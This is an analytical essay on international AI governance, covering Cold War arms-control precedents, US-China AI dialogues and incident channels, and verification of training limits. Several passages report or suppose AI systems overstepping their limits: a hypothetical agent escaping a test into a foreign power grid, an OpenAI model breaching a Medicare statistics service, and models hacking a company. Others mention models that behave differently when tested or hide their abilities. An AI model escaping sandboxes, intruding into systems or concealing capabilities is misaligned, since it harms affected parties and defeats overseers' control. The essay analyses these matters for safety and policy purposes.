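Some scholars think that several regimes can be safer than one. Different governments can try different policies and copy what works. A mistake in one regime may not spread to the others. Cihon and colleagues point out that a decentralised system fails completely only if all its parts fail at once. If blocs A and B have independent yearly risks of failure of 1 and 3 percent, the chance that both fail in the same year is 0.03 percent, while the chance that at least one fails is 3.97 percent.

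Which of these figures matters depends on the kind of harm. If A's rules fail to stop AI-assisted fraud and its banks lose money, B can carry on, help A recover and avoid the same mistake. But if A's rules fail to stop an engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody can control, B's better rules no longer protect anyone. The world then faces the 3.97 percent risk, and if the catastrophe is irreversible, nobody gets a chance to apply the lesson.

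Having different safety rules in each bloc can even increase the risk of catastrophe when a single failure harms everyone. Suppose both blocs rely on the same rule, which has a 2 percent chance of failing each year. It would fail in both blocs at once, so the yearly risk of catastrophe is 2 percent. If each bloc has its own rule, and each rule has an independent 2 percent chance of failing each year, the risk rises to 3.96 percent.

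Supporters of several regimes can answer that nobody knows in advance which rule has a 2 percent chance of failing. A world body might choose a rule with a 5 percent chance and apply it everywhere, which would be worse than the two separate rules. The risk of irreversible harm is therefore a reason to avoid careless experiments, but it doesn't show that a single authority would choose well.

Experiments with AI rules are safest where failures show up early and do little harm. For example, New York and California have chosen different deadlines for incident reports, and officials elsewhere can see which produces more useful warnings. Governments can compare audits and testing methods in the same way before they rely on them for the most dangerous models. This approach is too dangerous for release limits, because governments might discover that a limit is too weak only after a catastrophe.

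Variety also helps the search for defences, since one success is enough. If two laboratories with different methods each have a 30 percent chance of finding a defence, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51 percent. If both pursue the same idea, that chance may be no better than 30 percent.

These benefits shrink if the blocs do not share what they find. A near miss is the least harmful way to learn that a safety rule is inadequate, but reporting it may reveal a secret project or embarrass a government. If one bloc hides a near miss, the other may repeat the mistake.

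## Safety agreements between rivals outside their blocs

The United States and the Soviet Union led opposing military alliances and still made agreements that lowered the risk of nuclear war. On that precedent, Pax Silica and WAICO may matter little for catastrophic risk, because Washington and Beijing can deal with the worst dangers directly. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Only American and Chinese developers build models close to the frontier, so for now only they can cause the gravest harm.
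2. Each government can make its own developers obey.
3. On some dangers, each government would rather have both sides hold back than neither.
4. Each government can see whether the other complies, or the agreement is one that neither gains by breaking.
5. The two governments can therefore remove most of the catastrophic risk by agreeing with each other, whichever blocs other countries join.

The Cold War record mainly tests the premises about shared interests and visible compliance.

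### What the superpowers agreed

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a long letter from Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took nearly twelve hours to reach President Kennedy in a form he could read. In June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum to set up a hotline, which linked teleprinters rather than telephones. Its annex specified the cable route, a back-up radio circuit, the machines each side would supply, and each government's duty to deliver messages promptly to its leader. It did not define the emergencies that would justify using the line.

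The United States and the Soviet Union kept their hotline working because it cost little to run and neither gained anything from a misunderstanding. Operators sent test messages every hour, so either side would soon have noticed if the line failed. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, President Johnson used it to explain that American aircraft heading towards the fighting were going to help a damaged US ship. In a separate agreement in 1971, each government promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war.

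The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with a more frequent danger. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other at close range, and some had collided. The two navies agreed not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other's ships, to signal their intentions when manoeuvring nearby and to give several days' notice of dangerous exercises. They set no minimum distance between ships, which would have been hard to agree on and could have caused disputes later. Crews could see and photograph a breach, and naval officers met every year to review complaints in private. Each navy also had to expect retaliation in kind.

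The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty went much further, but it mostly restrained countries other than the superpowers. The superpowers chaired the negotiations jointly and in August 1967 presented identical drafts, with the article on inspections still blank. Moscow wanted above all to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands. Washington gave up a plan for a jointly manned NATO nuclear fleet, which had blocked agreement. Under the treaty, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check the nuclear material of members without nuclear weapons, but the superpowers' arsenals stayed closed to them. The inspectors did have access to Iraq, yet it hid a weapons programme from them until after its defeat in 1991.

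India, which had refused to join the treaty, tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. The next year the United States, the Soviet Union and five other exporters began meeting in London, in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They agreed on common conditions for selling nuclear equipment so that buyers could not play one supplier off against another. The guidelines are not legally binding, but members later began telling each other which sales they had refused, which made undercutting easier to spot. The group slowed the spread of the technology but did not stop it, since Pakistan built its bomb partly through private smuggling networks.

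### The biological weapons treaty and secret cheating

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositary governments, but within about two years it was building a secret weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that claimed to make medicines and vaccines.

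The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American officials who doubted them could not prove otherwise. The scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme became clear only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

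The lack of inspection only partly explains why the Biological Weapons Convention failed to prevent cheating, because the Incidents at Sea Agreement worked without inspectors. A ship's crew could see a breach of that agreement, while a laboratory growing bacteria for a weapon looks much like one growing them for a vaccine. The convention also posed the prisoner's dilemma described in the discussion of technical standards, and a breach stayed hidden for nearly two decades.

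| Agreement | How each side could check | Closest AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Hourly test messages | A channel for reporting AI incidents |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | Crews saw breaches, and the navies met yearly | Rules for AI agents that stray into foreign networks |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Inspections, but only of countries without the weapons | A ban on passing dangerous models to other states |
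| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Shared information about sales | Common conditions for selling advanced chips |
| Biological Weapons Convention | None that worked | A promise not to build a dangerous capability |

The precedents therefore support direct agreements on warnings and visible conduct much better than limits on what a closed laboratory may build. They also come from a period when both sides already had weapons they understood fairly well, while AI developers are still finding out what their models can do.

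### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They issued no joint text, and in their separate accounts the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions. No second round followed that year. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their summaries of the meeting. They set up no procedure for checking compliance, and a promise about who controls a nuclear launch would be extremely hard to check.

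Trade negotiators made the next advance. On 20 September 2026, during talks with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later, and each government then published a list of results.

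The two lists nearly match on AI. Both include a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. The dialogue is the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in the American text and the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in the Chinese text, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). According to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House also announced that both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) includes no such agreement and uses "AI" throughout.

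The difference in names is harmless as long as both sides mean the same technology. It could cause trouble if they had to decide which systems the channel covers, because many specialists use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than people. A government that wanted to avoid reporting an accident with an ordinary model could claim the model was not superintelligent. The texts also differ slightly on the timing of the next exchange, which the American one puts "by November 2026" and the Chinese one "in November 2026".

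Bessent later described a fuller agenda than either text contains. He expected the November talks to cover checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over consequential decisions, but China had not publicly accepted either topic. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that China's public summary listed neither.

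Reports of what the November meeting in Shenzhen produced rely even more on officials' accounts. After Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week later, neither side had explained how it would work.

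Bessent's wording is broader than the 2024 statement because it covers both conventional and nuclear operations. It is also vaguer, because nobody has defined a "major" operation, and a human might be "involved" by approving each target or by switching on a system that then chooses thousands of targets.

The leaders also discussed limits on AI in general. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) presented this as an agreement, while Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) emphasised their disagreement on the same day. Both accounts can be true if Trump accepts a few arrangements with China but rejects worldwide rules. Without a published text, it is unclear which guardrails he had in mind.

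| Meeting | In both governments' written accounts | Only in officials' remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | That talks took place | Each side's complaints |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing of substance |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | The likely agenda and the kind of warnings |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No agreed AI measure | A human role in major military operations |

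### Whether the dialogue met and the channel works

There is no public sign that the promised session of the AI Dialogue took place in November. The governments had not announced a date by 17 November. The presidents talked about AI two days later, and either government could count that as the "next exchange", but neither has publicly called it a session of the Dialogue. A meeting of leaders is also a poor substitute for one in which technical staff settle procedures. The presidents' next chance to talk is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

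The incident channel appears to be unfinished. A week after both governments announced it, Brown's *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026) still described a system that the United States would propose. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as under development. No public document specifies which officials would staff it, which incidents they would report or what they should do after an alert.

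The 1963 hotline was carrying messages ten weeks after the superpowers signed the memorandum, but ten weeks after the September summit neither government had announced that the AI channel was open. The channel's lack of staff matters more than its lack of a definition of an incident, since the hotline had no list of emergencies either. But Kennedy and Khrushchev could assume that both would recognise a nuclear crisis, whereas an AI incident may look like a fault, a crime or a deliberate attack.

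Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and enters the control network of a Chinese power company. Chinese engineers see commands arriving from the United States and cannot tell whether a human is directing them. If the American company discovers the escape first, its government could send China the agent's technical signature, the time it escaped and a request to cut the connection. Chinese officials would have to decide whether to believe the message, because a real attacker might send the same one. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria, a technical event could look like an attack.

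A warning would be more credible if the two teams had already exchanged many routine ones. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, call for a "habit of talking" before it is needed. At a Brookings Institution panel in October, Kyle Chan proposed "selective sharing", which could start with incidents already in the news (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026).

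Older communication channels between the United States and China give reason for caution about the AI talks. The two defence ministries set up a telephone link in 2008, but China's defence minister declined an American call in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. China had also cancelled talks on safety at sea in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. Beijing has tended to withhold such contacts when relations are bad, whereas the American and Soviet navies kept meeting through some of the worst years of the Cold War. The AI talks may be similarly vulnerable because they grew out of trade negotiations and could stop if those fail.

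In September the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum could help if an AI incident looked like an attack, but it is separate from the AI channel.

### Whether the blocs have got in the way

Rivalry between Pax Silica and WAICO has not blocked direct talks between the US and China. The 2024 talks lapsed before either bloc existed. China founded WAICO in July 2026, the State Department drafted its letter against dual membership in August, and the two presidents agreed on the AI Dialogue in September. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead even though the US Commerce Department had tightened its chip controls again three days earlier, this time including data centres abroad where Chinese customers rent computing power.

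There is also little evidence that the blocs prompted the talks. Bessent was already discussing guardrails with China in May, two months before WAICO's founding. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* links his remarks to new models such as Anthropic's Mythos and to efforts to help banks fix their software before attackers could exploit it. Fear of what the models could do is the more likely cause. Rivalry could have caused the missed November session, but slow preparation or a crowded summit would explain it equally well.

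The rivalry has affected what the two sides discuss. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Washington kept chip export controls out of its September proposal, although loosening them was one of Xi's main aims for the summit. This made a modest agreement easier but left the supply of chips unaddressed, and any serious limit on training would have to cover it.

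Bessent said in May that he did not think the talks would be happening if China were ahead in AI. If he was right, the talks depend on a shrinking American lead. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that the best Chinese models were about 3 percent behind the best American ones on benchmark scores, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. Yet the talks became more formal as the gap narrowed. Near-equality may encourage them, since a government that cannot count on staying ahead has more to gain from mutual restraint. The Cold War superpowers reached several of their agreements once their arsenals were roughly comparable.

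### Technical work that rivals can share

Rivals can do useful work together without agreeing on any limits. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, judge possible projects by whether they would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner a chance to do harm. They find that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable, because both sides need the same knowledge in these areas and it does little to make a model more capable.

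Cold War governments made similar distinctions. A safer Soviet arsenal was in America's interest too, so in the 1960s American officials let the Soviet Union learn the principle behind the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, but they did not hand over the designs.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested similar subjects for AI at the Brookings panel. They included evaluating the risk of losing control, testing models that behave differently once they recognise a test, and building sandboxes, the closed computing environments that keep a model from reaching the outside world. Applying Bucknall and colleagues' criteria to particular tasks gives roughly this ranking:

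| Task | Benefit to both sides | What could go wrong | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on terms and a form for incident reports | Fewer misunderstandings | A report may reveal a company's weakness | Low |
| Develop ways to check a training run without seeing the model | Future limits become possible | A partner may learn how to fool the checks | Low to moderate |
| Compare sandbox designs | Fewer escapes | A partner may learn how to break into one | Moderate |
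| Share biological weapons tests | Comparable results | The questions may help an attacker | High |
| Give a rival's testers access to an unreleased model | Direct evidence of its abilities | They may copy the model or its methods | Very high |

The order would change with the details. Two institutes could compare sandboxes using an old open model at little risk, while a detailed report about a weapons-related incident could reveal more than a careful test would. The table also omits the political risk that a government may cite harmless technical meetings as proof of restraint.

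The two countries can cooperate on methods even if their governments do not trust each other's results. A Chinese team could publish a way of detecting models that hide their abilities, and an American team could privately try it on its own models. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told the Brookings audience that arms control was not yet a suitable framework for AI because the sides see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. He thought standards and guidelines were more realistic. Shared technical work could produce some of the missing data, though it would not by itself change how leaders see the risks.

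### What checking a limit on training would need

A limit on training is much closer to the biological weapons treaty than to the hotline. If the two governments agreed that nobody may use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model without a joint safety review, inspectors would have to know where the chips are, what they have computed and whether any chips are undeclared.

Whether they can find the chips depends on where the limit is set. Developers get roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second from an advanced chip of the 2022 generation, or about 1.3 × 10²² a year. With cooling and other equipment, each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts.

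| Limit on training operations | Chips that would reach it in one year | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 80 | 0.1 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | 800 | 1.1 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ | 8,000 | 11 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ | 80,000 | 110 megawatts |

A building that draws 110 megawatts is hard to hide from satellites and electricity records, but one that draws 1 megawatt looks like many ordinary businesses. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a training run of any given size gets easier to hide every year. Because training methods also keep improving, governments would have to keep lowering the limit on the size of training runs, towards the sizes that are hardest for inspectors to detect.

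*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check training runs in declared data centres afterwards. The chips regularly record a fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if the weights change but does not reveal them. The developer later declares the data and settings it used. Inspectors then rerun randomly chosen stretches of the training and check whether they get the recorded fingerprints.

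Random checks can be quite effective. If a developer has falsified 5 percent of the stretches and inspectors test 60 of them, they have a 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent, chance of finding at least one false stretch. But the repeat run needs the real data and weights, so it must happen on a computer that neither side can use to steal or alter them. Inspectors will also find nothing if the developer trains the forbidden model on undeclared chips.

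Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent approaches, so that if one failed, others could still work. Three rely on security features in the chips or separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through protection for whistleblowers. An employee could reveal a secret data centre, as the defecting scientist revealed the Soviet weapons programme. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI this way, but that most of the technology has yet to be built or tested against a determined cheat.

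Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring close enough to reveal cheating may also reveal information that makes the inspected state less secure. A list of every large Chinese data centre would help inspectors count chips, but it would also help the US military choose targets. Fingerprints and sealed monitoring devices might ease this problem by letting inspectors check one fact without seeing everything else. Both governments would still have to trust the devices, so they would probably need to design them together.

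Neither government has publicly proposed such a limit to the other. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). The day before, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had told the UN Security Council that governments should start with small agreements everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and later build systems to check each other's commitments. The biological precedent shows the weakness of agreeing first and adding checks later. A ban without checks may be easy to sign, but it could give the more honest side a false sense of safety until the checks exist.

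### Where two powers need other countries

Developers in other countries could undermine even a well-verified agreement between two governments. An ability that only American and Chinese companies have today may be in open models within a year, so an agreement that assumes only two countries matter may soon be out of date. Defenders of a two-power agreement can reply that most of the strongest open models come from Chinese or American companies. The two governments could forbid their own companies to publish the weights of models above a certain level of danger, much as the superpowers agreed not to pass nuclear weapons to their allies.

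That reply works while other countries remain well behind, but it has a drawback for China's partners, since open models are a large part of what China offers WAICO's members. Open models can also be used for defence. Clément Delangue, who runs the AI company Hugging Face, told the Security Council that when OpenAI's models hacked his company, the safeguards in closed American models blocked his team from using them to respond. His team used an open Chinese model instead. A ban on publishing the most dangerous models would have to leave such defenders with effective tools.

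A government may need its allies' help to keep its side of a bargain. American companies design most of the best AI chips, but a Taiwanese company manufactures them, Dutch machines print their circuits and South Korean companies make much of their memory. If Washington promised Beijing that every new chip would carry a monitoring device, manufacturers in other countries would have to install it. A bloc can help its leader keep such a promise if the leader persuades the other members, as the United States has done before. The Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of chip-making machines in 2023, partly at its request, and NATO members gave up their share in the proposed nuclear fleet.

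Limiting China's chips raises a similar problem, and other countries can do less to help. As Chinese companies make more of their own chips, the United States can learn less about how many China has by controlling the supply. A limit would then depend on Beijing opening its factories or data centres to inspection, and no partner of either side could replace that access.

Countries left out of the talks may also reject the resulting agreement. Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". The Non-Proliferation Treaty met the same complaint. Countries without nuclear weapons won a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks from the nuclear powers. India still refused to join, and France and China stayed out until 1992. Defenders of such an agreement can reply that the treaty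 held back the spread of nuclear weapons without universal support, and that a country without frontier developers cannot immediately break a limit on AI.

Countries excluded from safety agreements between rivals can be harmed by AI long before they can develop it themselves. During a training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Even a perfectly working line between the United States and China would not have warned Australia, although Australia is a founding member of Pax Silica.

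*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a way to combine direct talks with wider membership. The agreement would start with a coalition led by the United States and China, limit the scale of training, and verify the limits by tracking chips and how developers use them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist yet. Under their plan, the two powers could write most of the rules, as the superpowers did in 1967, but they would still need other governments to control chips, admit inspectors and stop developers from moving to countries outside the agreement.
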